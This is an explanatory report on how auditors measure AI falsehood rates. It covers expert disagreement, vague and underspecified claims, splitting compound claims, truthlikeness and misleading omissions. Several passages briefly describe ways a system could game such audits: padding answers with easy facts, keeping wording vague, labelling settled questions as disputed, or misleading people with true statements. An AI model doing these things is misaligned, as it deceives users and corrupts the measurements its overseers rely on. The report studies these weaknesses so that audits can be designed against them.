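An AI system, like its auditor, has no warrant for stating one side of a question as fact if experts cannot settle the question and it has no better access to the truth than they do. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people should assert only what they know. By that standard, a system that flatly asserts a contested claim is at fault even if later research proves the claim true. Other philosophers require only good grounds for an assertion, and on Kelly's view an expert might have them even when colleagues disagree. An AI system that merely repeats one camp's conclusion has a weaker case for asserting it than such an expert does.

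Economists often state their own side of a dispute flatly, but it can be fair to demand more restraint from an AI system. Someone who asks it a single question may see only one answer, with no sign that specialists disagree, whereas anyone who reads Kaplan's comment in the poll can see Autor's beside it.

This reply to the argument for giving no verdict is convincing, but it doesn't make the contested claim false. The system's error is stating the claim too confidently. An auditor who marks both factual errors and overconfidence as "false" will report that a system gets facts wrong when it is actually too sure of itself. The system can correct its overconfidence by mentioning the dispute, but switching to the other side would repeat the error.

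A statement about what experts think is a separate claim with its own evidence, and it can be plainly true or false when the underlying question is open. If the Chicago panel stands in for leading US economists at the time of each poll, the verdicts come out as follows:

| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A $15 minimum wage by 2020 would substantially lower low-wage employment | None, but overconfident | 26% agreed, 24% disagreed |
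| Most leading economists think that it would | False | Only 26% agreed |
| Leading economists disagree about whether it would | True | 11 for, 10 against, 16 unsure |
| Leading economists disagree about whether a gold standard would improve price stability or employment | False | 93% rejected the idea |

The last row is meant to close a loophole. If auditors penalised only overconfidence, a developer could train a system to call everything disputed, and its users would think that settled questions were open. It would be even safer for the system to say "some economists think so", which is true of almost any position that a few economists hold. An auditor therefore has to check both whether an answer mentions a dispute and whether it conveys roughly how the experts divide.

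### The burden of proof in ProClaim-eval

Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, put the burden of proof on the claim. They built ProClaim-eval, a collection of 718 scientific claims, to test AI systems that check facts by searching the literature. A claim starts out unaccepted, and the evidence has to establish it. The systems choose between three labels:

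- "Support" means that the evidence directly backs the claim and is sufficient to conclude that it is at least highly likely to be true.
- "Refute" means either that the evidence contradicts the claim or that a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it.
- "Uncertain" means that relevant evidence exists but does not resolve the question, for instance because equally credible sources disagree.

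Under this scheme, a contested claim is "uncertain" and a claim without any evidence is "refuted". The unsupported claim gets the harsher label because a thorough search that finds nothing is evidence against it, provided that a true claim would have left some trace in the literature. Ai and colleagues state explicitly that "refute" means the evidence does not warrant accepting a claim, not that the claim is false. An auditor who adds all refuted claims to a falsehood rate therefore counts as false some claims that may only lack evidence.

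A poor search makes the problem worse. On 406 claims from molecular biology, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the gold labels 60.3% of the time when it read one abstract selected by experts, and 52.2% when it read five abstracts from an automatic search. In both cases it chose "refute" too often, because it treated a lack of support in the few texts it had as a reason to reject the claim. The literature contained much of the missing support, and a system that used the same model but searched in several rounds and kept a record of its findings matched the labels about 78% of the time.

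The gold labels contain no "uncertain" cases. Ai and colleagues took them from five databases that specialists maintain, and left out planets flagged as controversial and nuclear states whose existence is uncertain. The remaining cases include a long-lived excited state of the nucleus niobium-86, which physicists once reported and later showed not to exist. This selection can test whether systems find a scientific consensus, but not whether they recognise when there is none. An answer of "uncertain" never matches the gold label, and one system that gave this answer for 98% of the nuclear physics claims scored 2%.

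### The US government's rule on uncertainty

US government purchasing rules also address how AI systems should express uncertainty. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the first, models must be truthful when users seek facts or analysis and "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The order applies only to federal procurement.

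Under this wording, a model can be at fault for excessive confidence without anyone having to decide which side of a dispute is right. It puts missing and conflicting information under one rule and doesn't mention division among experts. Whether the rule applies depends largely on what counts as "reliable" information. The misleading headline about the vaccine study contradicted the journal's explanation, but that conflict creates no duty to express doubt if the headline is not reliable information. The order does not explain how to judge reliability, so a dispute about a model's answer could easily become a dispute about its sources.

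The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum issued on 11 December, requires agencies to include terms on compliance with the two principles in new contracts for language models, and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. An agency that wants more than the minimum documentation may ask how the developer has instructed a model to respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". It may also ask for scores that compare the model's accuracy or honesty on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The memorandum sets no pass mark for either.

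The order has no expiry date, but Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, says the memorandum will lapse on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office's director extends it. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate their own models. For contested claims, this means a vendor can choose which questions count as ambiguous and what counts as an adequate expression of doubt.

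## Claims with vague wording

Two raters can know every relevant fact and still disagree about a vague claim. Measuring a man can establish that he is 179 cm tall, but not whether he is "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, and that most of these are borderline only relative to some method of checking. For example, a boy may look neither clearly obese nor clearly not obese until his mother works out his body mass index. He is an absolute borderline case only if no inquiry could settle the question. An auditor can resolve relative borderline cases by getting better information, but careful raters may never agree on absolute ones.

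### Ambiguity, underspecification and generality

Ambiguity and generality resemble vagueness but need different treatment. The word "child" is ambiguous because it can mean a son or daughter of any age, or a young person. When it means a young person, it is also general, since it covers both boys and girls, and vague, since there is no exact age at which childhood ends. A speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but can't remove the vagueness this way, because intending "child" to mean "person under eighteen" doesn't give the word that meaning.

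An underspecified claim leaves out a time, place or comparison that its truth depends on. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The legal drinking age is 18", which is true in the UK but false in the United States. "Tall" is often underspecified as well as vague, because a claim that a man is tall may leave out the group he is being compared with. Adding "for an eighteenth-century French man" supplies the group, but some men in it were still borderline cases.

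| Feature | Example | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "He walked to the bank" | Find the intended meaning in the rest of the answer |
| Underspecification | "The legal drinking age is 18" | Add the country from the question or answer |
| Generality | "The winning number is prime" | Nothing, because the claim is true or false as it stands |
| Vagueness | "He is tall" | Use context to reduce the number of doubtful cases, or set a cut-off and report it |

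Setting a cut-off for a vague word changes the claim. If an auditor rewrites "he is tall" as "he is at least 180 cm tall", raters will agree that it is false of a man who is 179 cm tall, but the AI system's output did not include that threshold. The cut-off may still be a sensible convention if it is simple and fits the way people already use the word. The falsehood rate then depends partly on the cut-off, so readers need to know it.

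Auditors can also make a claim underspecified when they extract it from an answer. For example, an answer about British law may correctly give the drinking age as 18. If the extracted claim leaves out the country, raters who would have agreed about the original sentence might disagree about the claim.

### The sorites paradox

Vague words give rise to a puzzle that philosophers usually credit to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. Its name, the sorites paradox, comes from the Greek word for "heap", because the original version asks how many grains of wheat make a heap. With "tall", it runs as follows:

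1. A man who is 200 cm tall is tall.
2. If a man of a given height is tall, so is a man one millimetre shorter.
3. Therefore, a man who is 150 cm tall is tall.

Applying the second premise 500 times leads from the obvious truth to the absurd conclusion. The same reasoning in reverse, starting from a short man, leads to the conclusion that nobody is tall. The natural response is to reject the second premise, but in standard logic this means that at some height, being a single millimetre shorter makes a tall man no longer tall.

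The argument also seems to work for "most". If 190 of the 193 members of the United Nations hold a view, then most states hold it, and subtracting one state hardly seems to matter. Someone who takes "most" to mean "more than half" can stop the argument between 97 states and 96. But a reader who thinks 97 is too few for "most" has no equally obvious place to stop, and a rater of the "most states" claim in *NewsBench* might think the same.

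The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) describes a version called the forced march, which resembles a rater's job. A speaker has to classify a series of men one at a time, from tallest to shortest. She must switch from "tall" to "not tall" somewhere or end up calling the shortest man tall. Another competent speaker may switch a few centimetres earlier. Adding a "borderline" label does not remove the difficulty, because both speakers must then decide where "borderline" begins and ends. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

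### Four accounts of borderline cases

Philosophers disagree about where the sorites argument goes wrong, and their answers suggest different verdicts on the claim that the 179 cm man is tall. But they did not develop these theories as rules for labelling, and turning a theory into such a rule requires assumptions that it does not supply.

Epistemicists accept that one millimetre can make the difference between being tall and not being tall. According to Timothy Williamson, people's use of the word "tall" gives it a sharp boundary, but nobody can find out where it is. Suppose it is at 178.6 cm. A rater who calls a man of 178.7 cm tall is right only by luck, because she would have said the same about a man two millimetres shorter, who is not tall. On this view the claim about the 179 cm man has one correct verdict, so if two raters disagree, one of them is wrong.

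Epistemicism seems to favour a single gold label, but it gives no reason to think that a vote or an expert would find the correct one. An auditor could just as well label every borderline claim "unknown". Williamson also suggests that a word does not apply where people's use of it favours neither side, because a statement is false if nothing makes it true. This might justify marking borderline claims "false" by default. But an auditor who applied that rule separately to "he is thin" and "he is not thin" would mark both claims false, although epistemicists hold that one of them must be true. Supporters of epistemicism grant that hidden sharp boundaries are hard to believe in, and they cannot explain exactly how loose everyday usage produces them.

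Supervaluationists think people have never decided exactly where "tall" stops applying. They call a statement true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise, and false if it is false on every one. Alxatib and Pelletier illustrate this in *The Psychology of Vagueness* with cut-offs at 177, 180 and 182 cm. A man of 185 cm is tall on all three and a man of 170 cm on none. A man of 179 cm is tall on the first cut-off only, so the statement that he is tall is neither true nor false.

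An auditor could follow the same procedure and withhold a verdict whenever reasonable readings differ, though this would let an AI system avoid "false" verdicts by keeping its wording vague. The theory also does not determine whether the falsehood rate should cover only false claims, which would exclude these cases, or all claims that are not true, which would include them. Using the cut-offs does not require the auditor to withhold a verdict. Subvaluationists use the same cut-offs but call a statement true if it is true on at least one of them and false if it is false on at least one, so the claim about the 179 cm man is both true and false.

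Critics of supervaluationism point out that, wherever the cut-off for "tall" is set, some man counts as tall while a man one millimetre shorter does not. Supervaluationists therefore have to accept that such a boundary exists, while denying that any particular height is the boundary. The range of reasonable cut-offs is also vague, so auditors may disagree about whether 177 cm belongs in it.

On degree theories, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, and "he is tall" becomes slightly less true with each millimetre of height lost. Each step of the sorites argument is then almost true, and the small errors add up. This fits a graded verdict such as the accuracy scores that Evans and colleagues proposed. But it is hard to say what would make a claim true to degree 0.62 and not 0.63, and the theory replaces the one artificial boundary it was designed to avoid with infinitely many. The usual rule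 for "or" causes another problem. It makes "he is tall or of average height" only as true as the truer of its two parts, although a cautious speaker might be willing to assert the whole statement but neither part alone.

Using raters' scores to measure degrees of truth requires a further assumption. If half the raters call a man tall, the claim that he is tall is not necessarily half true, because the raters would also split this way if each used a sharp cut-off but their cut-offs differed.

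Contextualists hold that what a vague word applies to shifts with the situation, for instance with what the speaker has already said. Stewart Shapiro adds that competent speakers have some discretion. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, one speaker can correctly call a borderline case a child if the audience doesn't object, while another could correctly decline to. This suggests that raters may legitimately differ and that an auditor should accept both verdicts.

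But in an audit the speaker is the AI system. If speakers have discretion over borderline cases, a rater should arguably accept whatever the system said about the 179 cm man, which would make "true" the default rating for borderline claims. Diana Raffman's multiple-range theory, which is not contextualist, gives more direct support for letting raters differ. She argues that a vague word has several equally permissible stopping places even in a single context. Among ballerinas in 2024, one competent speaker might stop applying "old" at 33 and another at 32.

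One objection to contextualism is that the paradox survives when the context stays fixed. Jason Stanley constructs a long sentence of the form "if that is a heap then that is too, and if that is, then that is", in which the word "heap" appears only once and so cannot change its meaning. A separate objection, to the idea of discretion, is that borderline cases differ from optional spellings. Learning that "judgement" is also a correct spelling is no reason to stop writing "judgment", but learning that a ferry is only borderline seaworthy is a reason to stop asserting that it is seaworthy. So raters who recognise a case as borderline should perhaps withdraw their opposing verdicts and agree to give none.

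### How people judge a borderline case

In 2011 Alxatib and Pelletier published an experiment on how people actually judge such cases. They showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada a picture of five men in a police line-up, whose heights ranged from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches. The students marked four statements about each man "true", "false" or "can't tell", in random order. They agreed almost completely about the extremes: 98.7% called the tallest man tall, and 1.3% said this of the shortest. The man in the middle, at 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm), divided them:

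| Statement about the 5′11″ man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

When students judged a man of borderline height, 67.1% rejected "not tall" but only 46.1% accepted "tall". The figures differ because 21% of the students called both statements false, so rejecting a statement is not the same as accepting its opposite. The wording of a claim therefore affects how often raters call it false, even when the facts are the same. An AI system that described this man as "not tall" would get many more "false" verdicts than one that described him as "tall".

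The apparent contradiction in the third row is a problem for several of the theories. "Tall and not tall" is always false under epistemicism and supervaluationism, yet more students accepted it than rejected it. The usual degree theory can give it a middling value, but never a higher one than "not tall" alone, yet nearly 45% of students accepted "tall and not tall" and only 25% accepted "not tall". Defenders of these theories can reply that people's answers don't always reflect the literal meaning of a sentence. Alxatib and Pelletier think people take "tall" strictly when it stands alone, and more loosely when the strict reading would make a sentence absurd. Three other studies from 2011 to 2013 also found that many people accept such contradictions about borderline cases, according to a research abstract on Stockholm University's website.

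Similar data can support rival theories. In an earlier study by Bonini and colleagues, one group of Italian students gave the smallest height that makes it true to call a man tall, and another gave the greatest height that makes it false. In the first trial, the averages were 178.3 cm and 167.2 cm respectively. Bonini and colleagues took the 11 cm gap as a sign that people believe in a sharp boundary but answer cautiously because they are unsure where it is. Alxatib and Pelletier read the gap as a range of heights at which neither answer is true. They argue that if uncertainty about the boundary made people cautious, students in their own experiment should have chosen "can't tell" more often.

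Fewer than one student in ten chose "can't tell" for either of the simple statements, which also matters for auditors. The students may have avoided it because it sounds like an admission of ignorance. Alxatib and Pelletier warn that if there were an explicit middle option, raters might reserve "true" for statements that are completely true. Some of the students' disagreement may also have come from underspecification rather than vagueness, because the statements did not specify whether to compare the man with the others in the picture or with men in general.

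### Disagreement in AmbiFC

The line-up experiment used a case that the researchers expected to be borderline. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues built *AMBIFC* (2024), a dataset of 10,722 claims, from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, so that the claims would reflect what people want to know. Online workers turned each question into a claim and kept as much of its wording as possible. For example, "is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild".

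Other workers compared each claim with passages of up to 20 sentences from a Wikipedia page. They decided whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral. They could also mark a verdict as uncertain, or a neutral passage as relevant. Two people judged every passage, and if either found supporting or refuting evidence, three more people judged it, which gave at least five verdicts. The researchers trained the workers and found that they had broken the guidelines in about 3% of the tasks sampled for review, so carelessness probably explains only a small part of the disagreement.

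Thorne and colleagues counted the kinds of disagreement in an earlier version of the data:

| Verdicts on the same passage | Annotation tasks |
|---|---|
| All the same | 63,201 |
| Supported and neutral | 20,366 |
| Refuted and neutral | 10,778 |
| Supported and refuted | 6,248 |

The most common disagreements were about whether a passage contained enough evidence for a verdict, and only about a sixth were between "supported" and "refuted". These counts may overlap, because a passage that received all three verdicts could belong to several groups. In the 2024 version, however, about a fifth of the 33,155 passages with at least five verdicts had at least one "supported" and one "refuted". An auditor who had to label these passages true or false would contradict some of the verdicts either way.

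Workers who disagreed often relied on different parts of a passage. In a subset of passages with mixed verdicts, Glockner and colleagues found that agreement on which sentences counted as evidence was low, with an alpha of only 0.26. Among workers who reached the same verdict, it was 0.57. Asking raters to record the sentence behind each verdict can therefore help an auditor see why the raters differ.

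Workers also agreed less on a passage's verdict when at least one of them had signalled doubt, either by marking a verdict as uncertain or by marking a neutral passage as relevant. Among passages with at least five verdicts, alpha was 0.21 where someone had done so and 0.55 where nobody had.

To find out what in the wording caused disagreement, the researchers selected 384 claims with their evidence and noted what kind of inference, if any, a reader needed to reach a verdict. They then estimated how much each kind lowered agreement, allowing for the length of the texts and for words such as "not":

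| Kind of inference | Example claim | Effect on alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | −0.65 |
| Underspecification | You cannot have a skunk as a pet | −0.61 |
| Judging what is probable | It is rare to have six wisdom teeth | −0.56 |
| Presupposition (something the text takes for granted) | The Queen Anne's Revenge was a real ship | −0.38 |
| Implicature (something the text suggests without stating) | Red-eared sliders can live in the ocean | −0.30 |
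| Unclear reference | Steve Carell will appear in season 9 of The Office | −0.30 |

Vagueness and underspecification had the largest effects, but the researchers' categories don't quite match the distinctions drawn above. The Gibraltar claim divided people because "can" may mean "is possible" or "is legally allowed". This is ambiguity, which an auditor could resolve by finding out which meaning the AI system was using. The claim about wisdom teeth contains a vague word, "rare", but the researchers put that claim in a different category. The figure of −0.65 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of borderline cases.

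The skunk claim did not say which country it was about. The passage said that keeping a skunk without a licence is legal in Britain. Five of seven workers thought this refuted the claim, one thought it supported the claim and one was neutral. If the claim had said "in Britain", the passage would plainly have refuted it. Nobody rewrote such claims and collected new verdicts, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement clearer wording would remove.

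Together, the kinds of inference and the other features of the text explained 37% of the variation in agreement. Two people classified 20 of the 384 claims in a trial, reaching a kappa of 0.67, and one linguist then classified the other 364 alone, so the results depend heavily on one person's reading. Agreement was comparatively low for claims that were vague or underspecified or had unclear references, even where nobody had flagged a problem. Raters often seem not to notice that a claim can be read another way, so an auditor who waits for them to report doubts will miss some of these claims.

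The verdicts in AmbiFC concern single passages, not a claim's overall truth. In the earlier version, 15% of claims had both supporting and refuting passages, often because the passages described different places or times.

A single gold label would also hide much of the disagreement. It would match 93.4% of the individual verdicts on test passages that no one had flagged, but only 66.9% on those that someone had. The researchers trained language models of the time to predict how the verdicts on each passage were distributed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best of these models scored 0.83, while similar models trained to give one verdict scored about 0.76.

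## Claims that are partly true

Raters can disagree about a precisely worded claim if it is only partly true. Fact-checkers often call such a claim "half true", but the label covers several faults. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), a paper on automated fact-checking, defines a half-true statement as "partially accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context". An auditor has to distinguish false parts, small inaccuracies and missing context, because a check for one can miss the others.

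A compound claim joins several statements, at least one of which is false or doubtful. The Florida Democratic Party said in a television advertisement that Rick Scott, then the state's governor, "cut education to pay for even more tax breaks" for corporations. *Beware of deception* (2023) reports that the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated this half true. PolitiFact did not dispute that both kinds of cut had happened, but found the causal link between them "murkier than the ad lets on". The case is hard because the doubt lies in the words "to pay for" rather than in a separate statement.

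An approximation can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. If an AI system says a train leaves at 2 p.m. when it leaves at 1.57, the error would hardly matter to someone planning a rough itinerary, but a passenger who arrives at 2 will miss the train.

A misleading omission is an accurate statement that leads people to a false conclusion because of what it leaves out. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, describes a social media post that compared changes in US poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. The figures were accurate, but readers would probably conclude from them that Trump's policies had reduced poverty and Biden's had increased it. The post gave too little attention to the pandemic, temporary relief programmes and the choice of poverty measure. Since the figures are correct, a rater has to judge how much context a short post should include.

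### Splitting compound claims

An auditor can split a compound claim into smaller claims and check each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method for long AI-written texts. Three AI systems of the time wrote biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short sentences that convey one piece of information, and other annotators checked these against Wikipedia. A system's score was the average share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT.

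About 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. Raters who judge whole sentences need a "partly supported" label for these, but Min and colleagues warn that the label can be subjective and lead to low agreement. Rejecting every sentence that contains an error would treat a sentence with one error the same as one that is entirely false. When two people independently checked the same atomic facts, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on which system wrote the text. But Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain few vague or debatable statements, so agreement may be lower on other subjects.

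The number of parts affects the falsehood rate. In the sentence "Mary I was the daughter of Henry VIII and Catherine of Aragon, became queen in 1553 and was succeeded by her half-brother Edward," the last part is false, because Edward reigned before her.

| How the auditor splits the sentence | Claims | False | Falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Parents, accession, successor | 3 | 1 | 33% |
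| Father and mother as separate claims | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| "Edward was her half-brother" as a further claim | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Each extra split makes the sentence look more accurate by adding a true claim to the denominator, even though the sentence and its mistake haven't changed. An AI system can get the same benefit by padding its answers with easy facts. The calculation also weights every claim equally, so naming the wrong successor counts no more than getting a minor date wrong.

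One mistake can also produce several dubious claims. If the next sentence described Edward's coronation after Mary's death, a rater would have to decide whether to count that as a new error. Min and colleagues had annotators label a fact "irrelevant" if it depended on an earlier error or was unrelated to the person. Their published scores include these facts in the denominator, and excluding them would raise ChatGPT's score from 58% to about 65%.

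If the audit needs one verdict for the whole sentence, the auditor has to combine the verdicts on its parts. *CREDENCE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting claims, describes two rules for doing this. Under a majority rule, the sentence about Mary is true because two of its three parts are true. Under a stricter rule, a sentence is refuted if any part is refuted, and uncertain if no part is refuted but at least one is uncertain. The stricter rule gives the same verdict however finely the auditor splits the sentence, as long as the parts preserve its meaning.

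### Disagreement over how finely to split

Auditors have no agreed definition of an atomic fact. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) gives the example "The dog was brown and very tall." One annotator might list two facts, the dog's colour and its height, while another might add a third, that there was a dog.

Schmidt and colleagues split 13 German administrative documents into atomic facts by hand, with two people working independently on three of them. Seven language models split 800 documents, following a written version of the guidelines the people used. When the researchers matched similar facts across the lists, agreement varied widely between people, between models, and between people and models, even though the guidelines had been revised several times. Annotators differed most over how finely to divide sentences containing "and" or "if", and over whether to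 repeat a condition in every fact it governed. The comparison between people rests on only three documents, and the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer ones may be more consistent.

Leaving out a condition can change a verdict, as leaving out the country did for the legal drinking age. If an annotator shortens "residents over 65 can apply for a free pass" to "residents can apply for a free pass", a true sentence becomes a false claim. Schmidt and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between simple facts, which may depend on hidden context, and independent facts, which become long. *CREDENCE* reports that FActScore-style splitting is often too fine and weakens qualifiers and references to sources.

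A completeness test can catch some of these losses. *DecMetrics* (2025) uses a language model to estimate whether the parts together support the original claim. "Scott cut education" and "Scott gave corporations tax breaks" would fail, because both could be true even if he made the decisions for unrelated reasons. To pass, the list needs a third claim, that he cut education to pay for the tax breaks. But that claim restates almost all of the original, so splitting has only isolated the point on which raters disagree.

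*The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests another safeguard, in which a model rechecks each part with the full claim in view. *TriQua* (2026) instead instructs a model to write each simple fact as two things and the relation between them. A fixed form leaves annotators less to decide, though the choice of form is itself a convention. An auditor comparing several AI systems should therefore apply one splitting procedure to all of them and publish it. Reporting the share of sentences that contain any false claim also helps, because further splitting does not change that share if the parts keep their meaning.

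### Truthlikeness

When a claim is an approximation, the auditor needs to know how close it is to the truth. Philosophers call this closeness truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. Karl Popper proposed a definition of it in the 1960s because he wanted to explain how science could progress even if all its theories turned out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) sets out his definition, under which one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without more false ones, or fewer false consequences without fewer true ones.

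In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other. Suppose a theory implies a falsehood *f*, and someone extends it to imply a new truth *t* as well. The extended theory then implies "*f* and *t*", which is false because *f* is. The original theory did not imply this, because it did not imply *t*, so adding a truth has also added a falsehood.

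Removing a falsehood fails for a similar reason. Suppose the theory stops implying *f* but still implies another falsehood, *g*. It must also stop implying "either *g* is false or *f* is true", because that statement and *g* together imply *f*. The lost statement was true, since *g* is false. The solar system has eight planets, but on Popper's definition "there are nine planets" is therefore no closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets".

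Tichý and Risto Hilpinen proposed an alternative, the likeness approach, which measures how much the situation a claim describes resembles the real one. Suppose that tomorrow will be hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy and windy" is wrong about one feature, and "cold, dry and still" is wrong about all three, so the first forecast is closer. If a forecast leaves some features open, one version of the approach averages the errors over all the kinds of weather the forecast allows.

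On that measure, the false forecast "hot, rainy and still" has a distance of 1, while the empty truth "it will be hot or it won't" has a distance of 1.5. A falsehood rate ranks them in the opposite order because it counts only the forecast as an error. An AI system can therefore lower its falsehood rate by making less informative claims.

Miller objected that the number of errors depends on the vocabulary. Call the weather "minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is hot and windy or neither. Someone can describe every kind of weather with "hot", "minnesotan" and "arizonan" just as fully as with the ordinary words, but the count of errors changes:

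| Forecast | Errors in hot, rainy, windy | Errors in hot, minnesotan, arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

Some philosophers reply that "rainy" refers to a real feature of the world and "minnesotan" does not. An auditor can prefer the ordinary words for a more modest reason, which is that users ask about rain. Still, the objection shows that poor guidelines are not the only reason splitting is difficult. Two people who agree completely about the weather and about what a forecast says can still count a different number of mistakes in it.

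### Setting a tolerance

Claims about a single quantity are easier, because the auditor can measure the error directly and only has to decide how much to allow. Suppose a city has 1,048,000 inhabitants and an AI system says it has a million. The error is 4.6%, which is small enough for someone who wants to know whether the city is larger than another with half a million people, but may be too large for a health official calculating how many vaccine doses to order. A sensible tolerance is the largest error that would not affect what the user is trying to do.

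How much error is acceptable also depends on the wording, since "about a million" allows for more than "1,000,000". It may need to depend on the direction of the error as well. An answer of 2 p.m. is three minutes off whether the train leaves at 1.57 or 2.03, but a passenger who relies on it would miss the earlier train and would only have a short wait for the later one.

Some nearly true claims have no natural scale on which an auditor can measure how wrong they are. An AI-written biography in the data of Min and colleagues said that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been his league's Pitcher of the Year, when he had been Pitcher of the Week. Only one word is wrong, but the two honours are very different, so an auditor could call this a small error about an award or a large exaggeration of his career.

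A tolerance, like any cut-off, leaves some borderline cases, but it gives all raters the same rule. This would have helped with the examples that Seo and colleagues found ambiguous because of rounding. The auditor should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, as with the threshold for expert disagreement.

### Why splitting cannot reveal a misleading omission

If an accurate statement misleads by omission, splitting it into smaller claims does not reveal the problem, because each claim is true. Min and colleagues describe an AI-written biography of Mary I that mentions she was queen, then explains how she lost her place in the line of succession and how her half-brother took the throne, but not how she regained her place. The biography gets a high score because Wikipedia supports its individual facts. Min and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not suit text that deceives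 implicitly.

Leaving something out is not always misleading. The biography of Mary is incomplete, but a reader is more likely to notice that something is missing than to draw a false conclusion. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight common types of omission in news, including missing background, missing comparisons and played-down risks. Another of the eight, simplifying complex issues, was more common in real news than in fake news. Yi therefore defines misleadingness as the difference between the conclusion a message encourages and the conclusion the evidence supports. To identify that difference, a rater has to consider the whole message and what its audience is likely to know.

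### Detecting misleading omissions

AI models can detect many misleading omissions when they have the missing information. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,000 news previews, each with a headline and a picture. Language models described what a reader would understand from the preview alone and from the full article, then judged whether the difference was misleading. The researchers kept only previews on which two models agreed, and balanced the set so that half were misleading.

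They then tested other models, which could read both the preview and the article. A small model (8 billion parameters) found 42% of the misleading previews, and a large one (235 billion) found 76%. After they trained the small model on the task, it found 88%, but it also wrongly flagged 16% of the previews that were not misleading, compared with 4% for the large model.

False alarms matter much more when misleading answers are rare. Suppose that 50 of an AI system's 1,000 answers are misleading, and that the detectors work as well on these answers as they did on the previews:

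| | Large model | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading answers it finds, out of 50 | 38 | 44 |
| Other answers it wrongly flags, out of 950 | 38 | 152 |
| Misleading rate it reports | 7.6% | 19.6% |

The true rate is 5%. The small model finds more of the misleading answers but overstates the rate almost fourfold. Results on real answers could be worse, because the filter removed previews that the two labelling models labelled differently, and these probably included many of the hardest cases.

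Models perform worse when they are not given the information that a claim leaves out. Yi collected 2,216 messages that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Omission or selective presentation was the main fault in 17.6% of those with an identified fault. Yi gave five models a short description of each message and its context, without the fact-checkers' evidence, and asked them to identify the main fault. Yi scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model finds most cases and raises few false alarms. For omission, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best at 0.463, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.276.

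The same models were good at working out what a reader would conclude, and between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the reference interpretation. They could often tell what a message suggested, but not that missing context made it misleading. The study provides little evidence of how often they would wrongly label a message misleading, because only 63 of the 2,216 messages were not misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol also extracted the evidence behind the reference labels, which may have favoured that model, although people checked the evidence.

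Missing background and conditions accounted for 67% of the misleading cases in the news previews, so a rater's most useful step may be to look for background and write down what is missing. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) has a model state the omitted fact in words instead of only flagging a gap. A second rater can then check whether the fact is true and whether it would change a reader's conclusion. The method in *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) infers what a claim is meant to suggest and estimates how much the omitted information matters. Tang and colleagues report that adding it to existing fact-checking systems raised F1 on half-true claims by up to 16 points out of 100.

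### Whether to count misleading claims as false

How an audit should treat a partly true claim depends on which kind of truthfulness it measures. Evans and colleagues call a system broadly truthful if, among other things, it avoids misleading people with true statements, is clear and informative, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. The narrow standard they propose covers only false statements, so a particular listener's reaction is irrelevant and the system may almost always stay silent. They would also like AI systems to be broadly truthful, but developers could not tell exactly what a broad standard required, and evaluators would struggle to apply it fairly.

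There is a good case against ignoring misleading answers. Someone left with a false belief about poverty is no better off because every figure in the answer was correct. Evans and colleagues also expect AI systems to get better at misleading people without breaking any fixed rule, so a developer that trains a system only to avoid false statements may produce one that misleads in other ways.

Adding answers that mislead by omission to the falsehood rate would cause the same confusion as adding overconfident ones, because readers could not tell whether a system makes up figures or reports real ones selectively. The units also differ, since individual claims are false, while an omission usually makes the answer as a whole misleading. It is clearer to report the share of false claims and the share of misleading answers separately, with the error rates of whatever method identified them.

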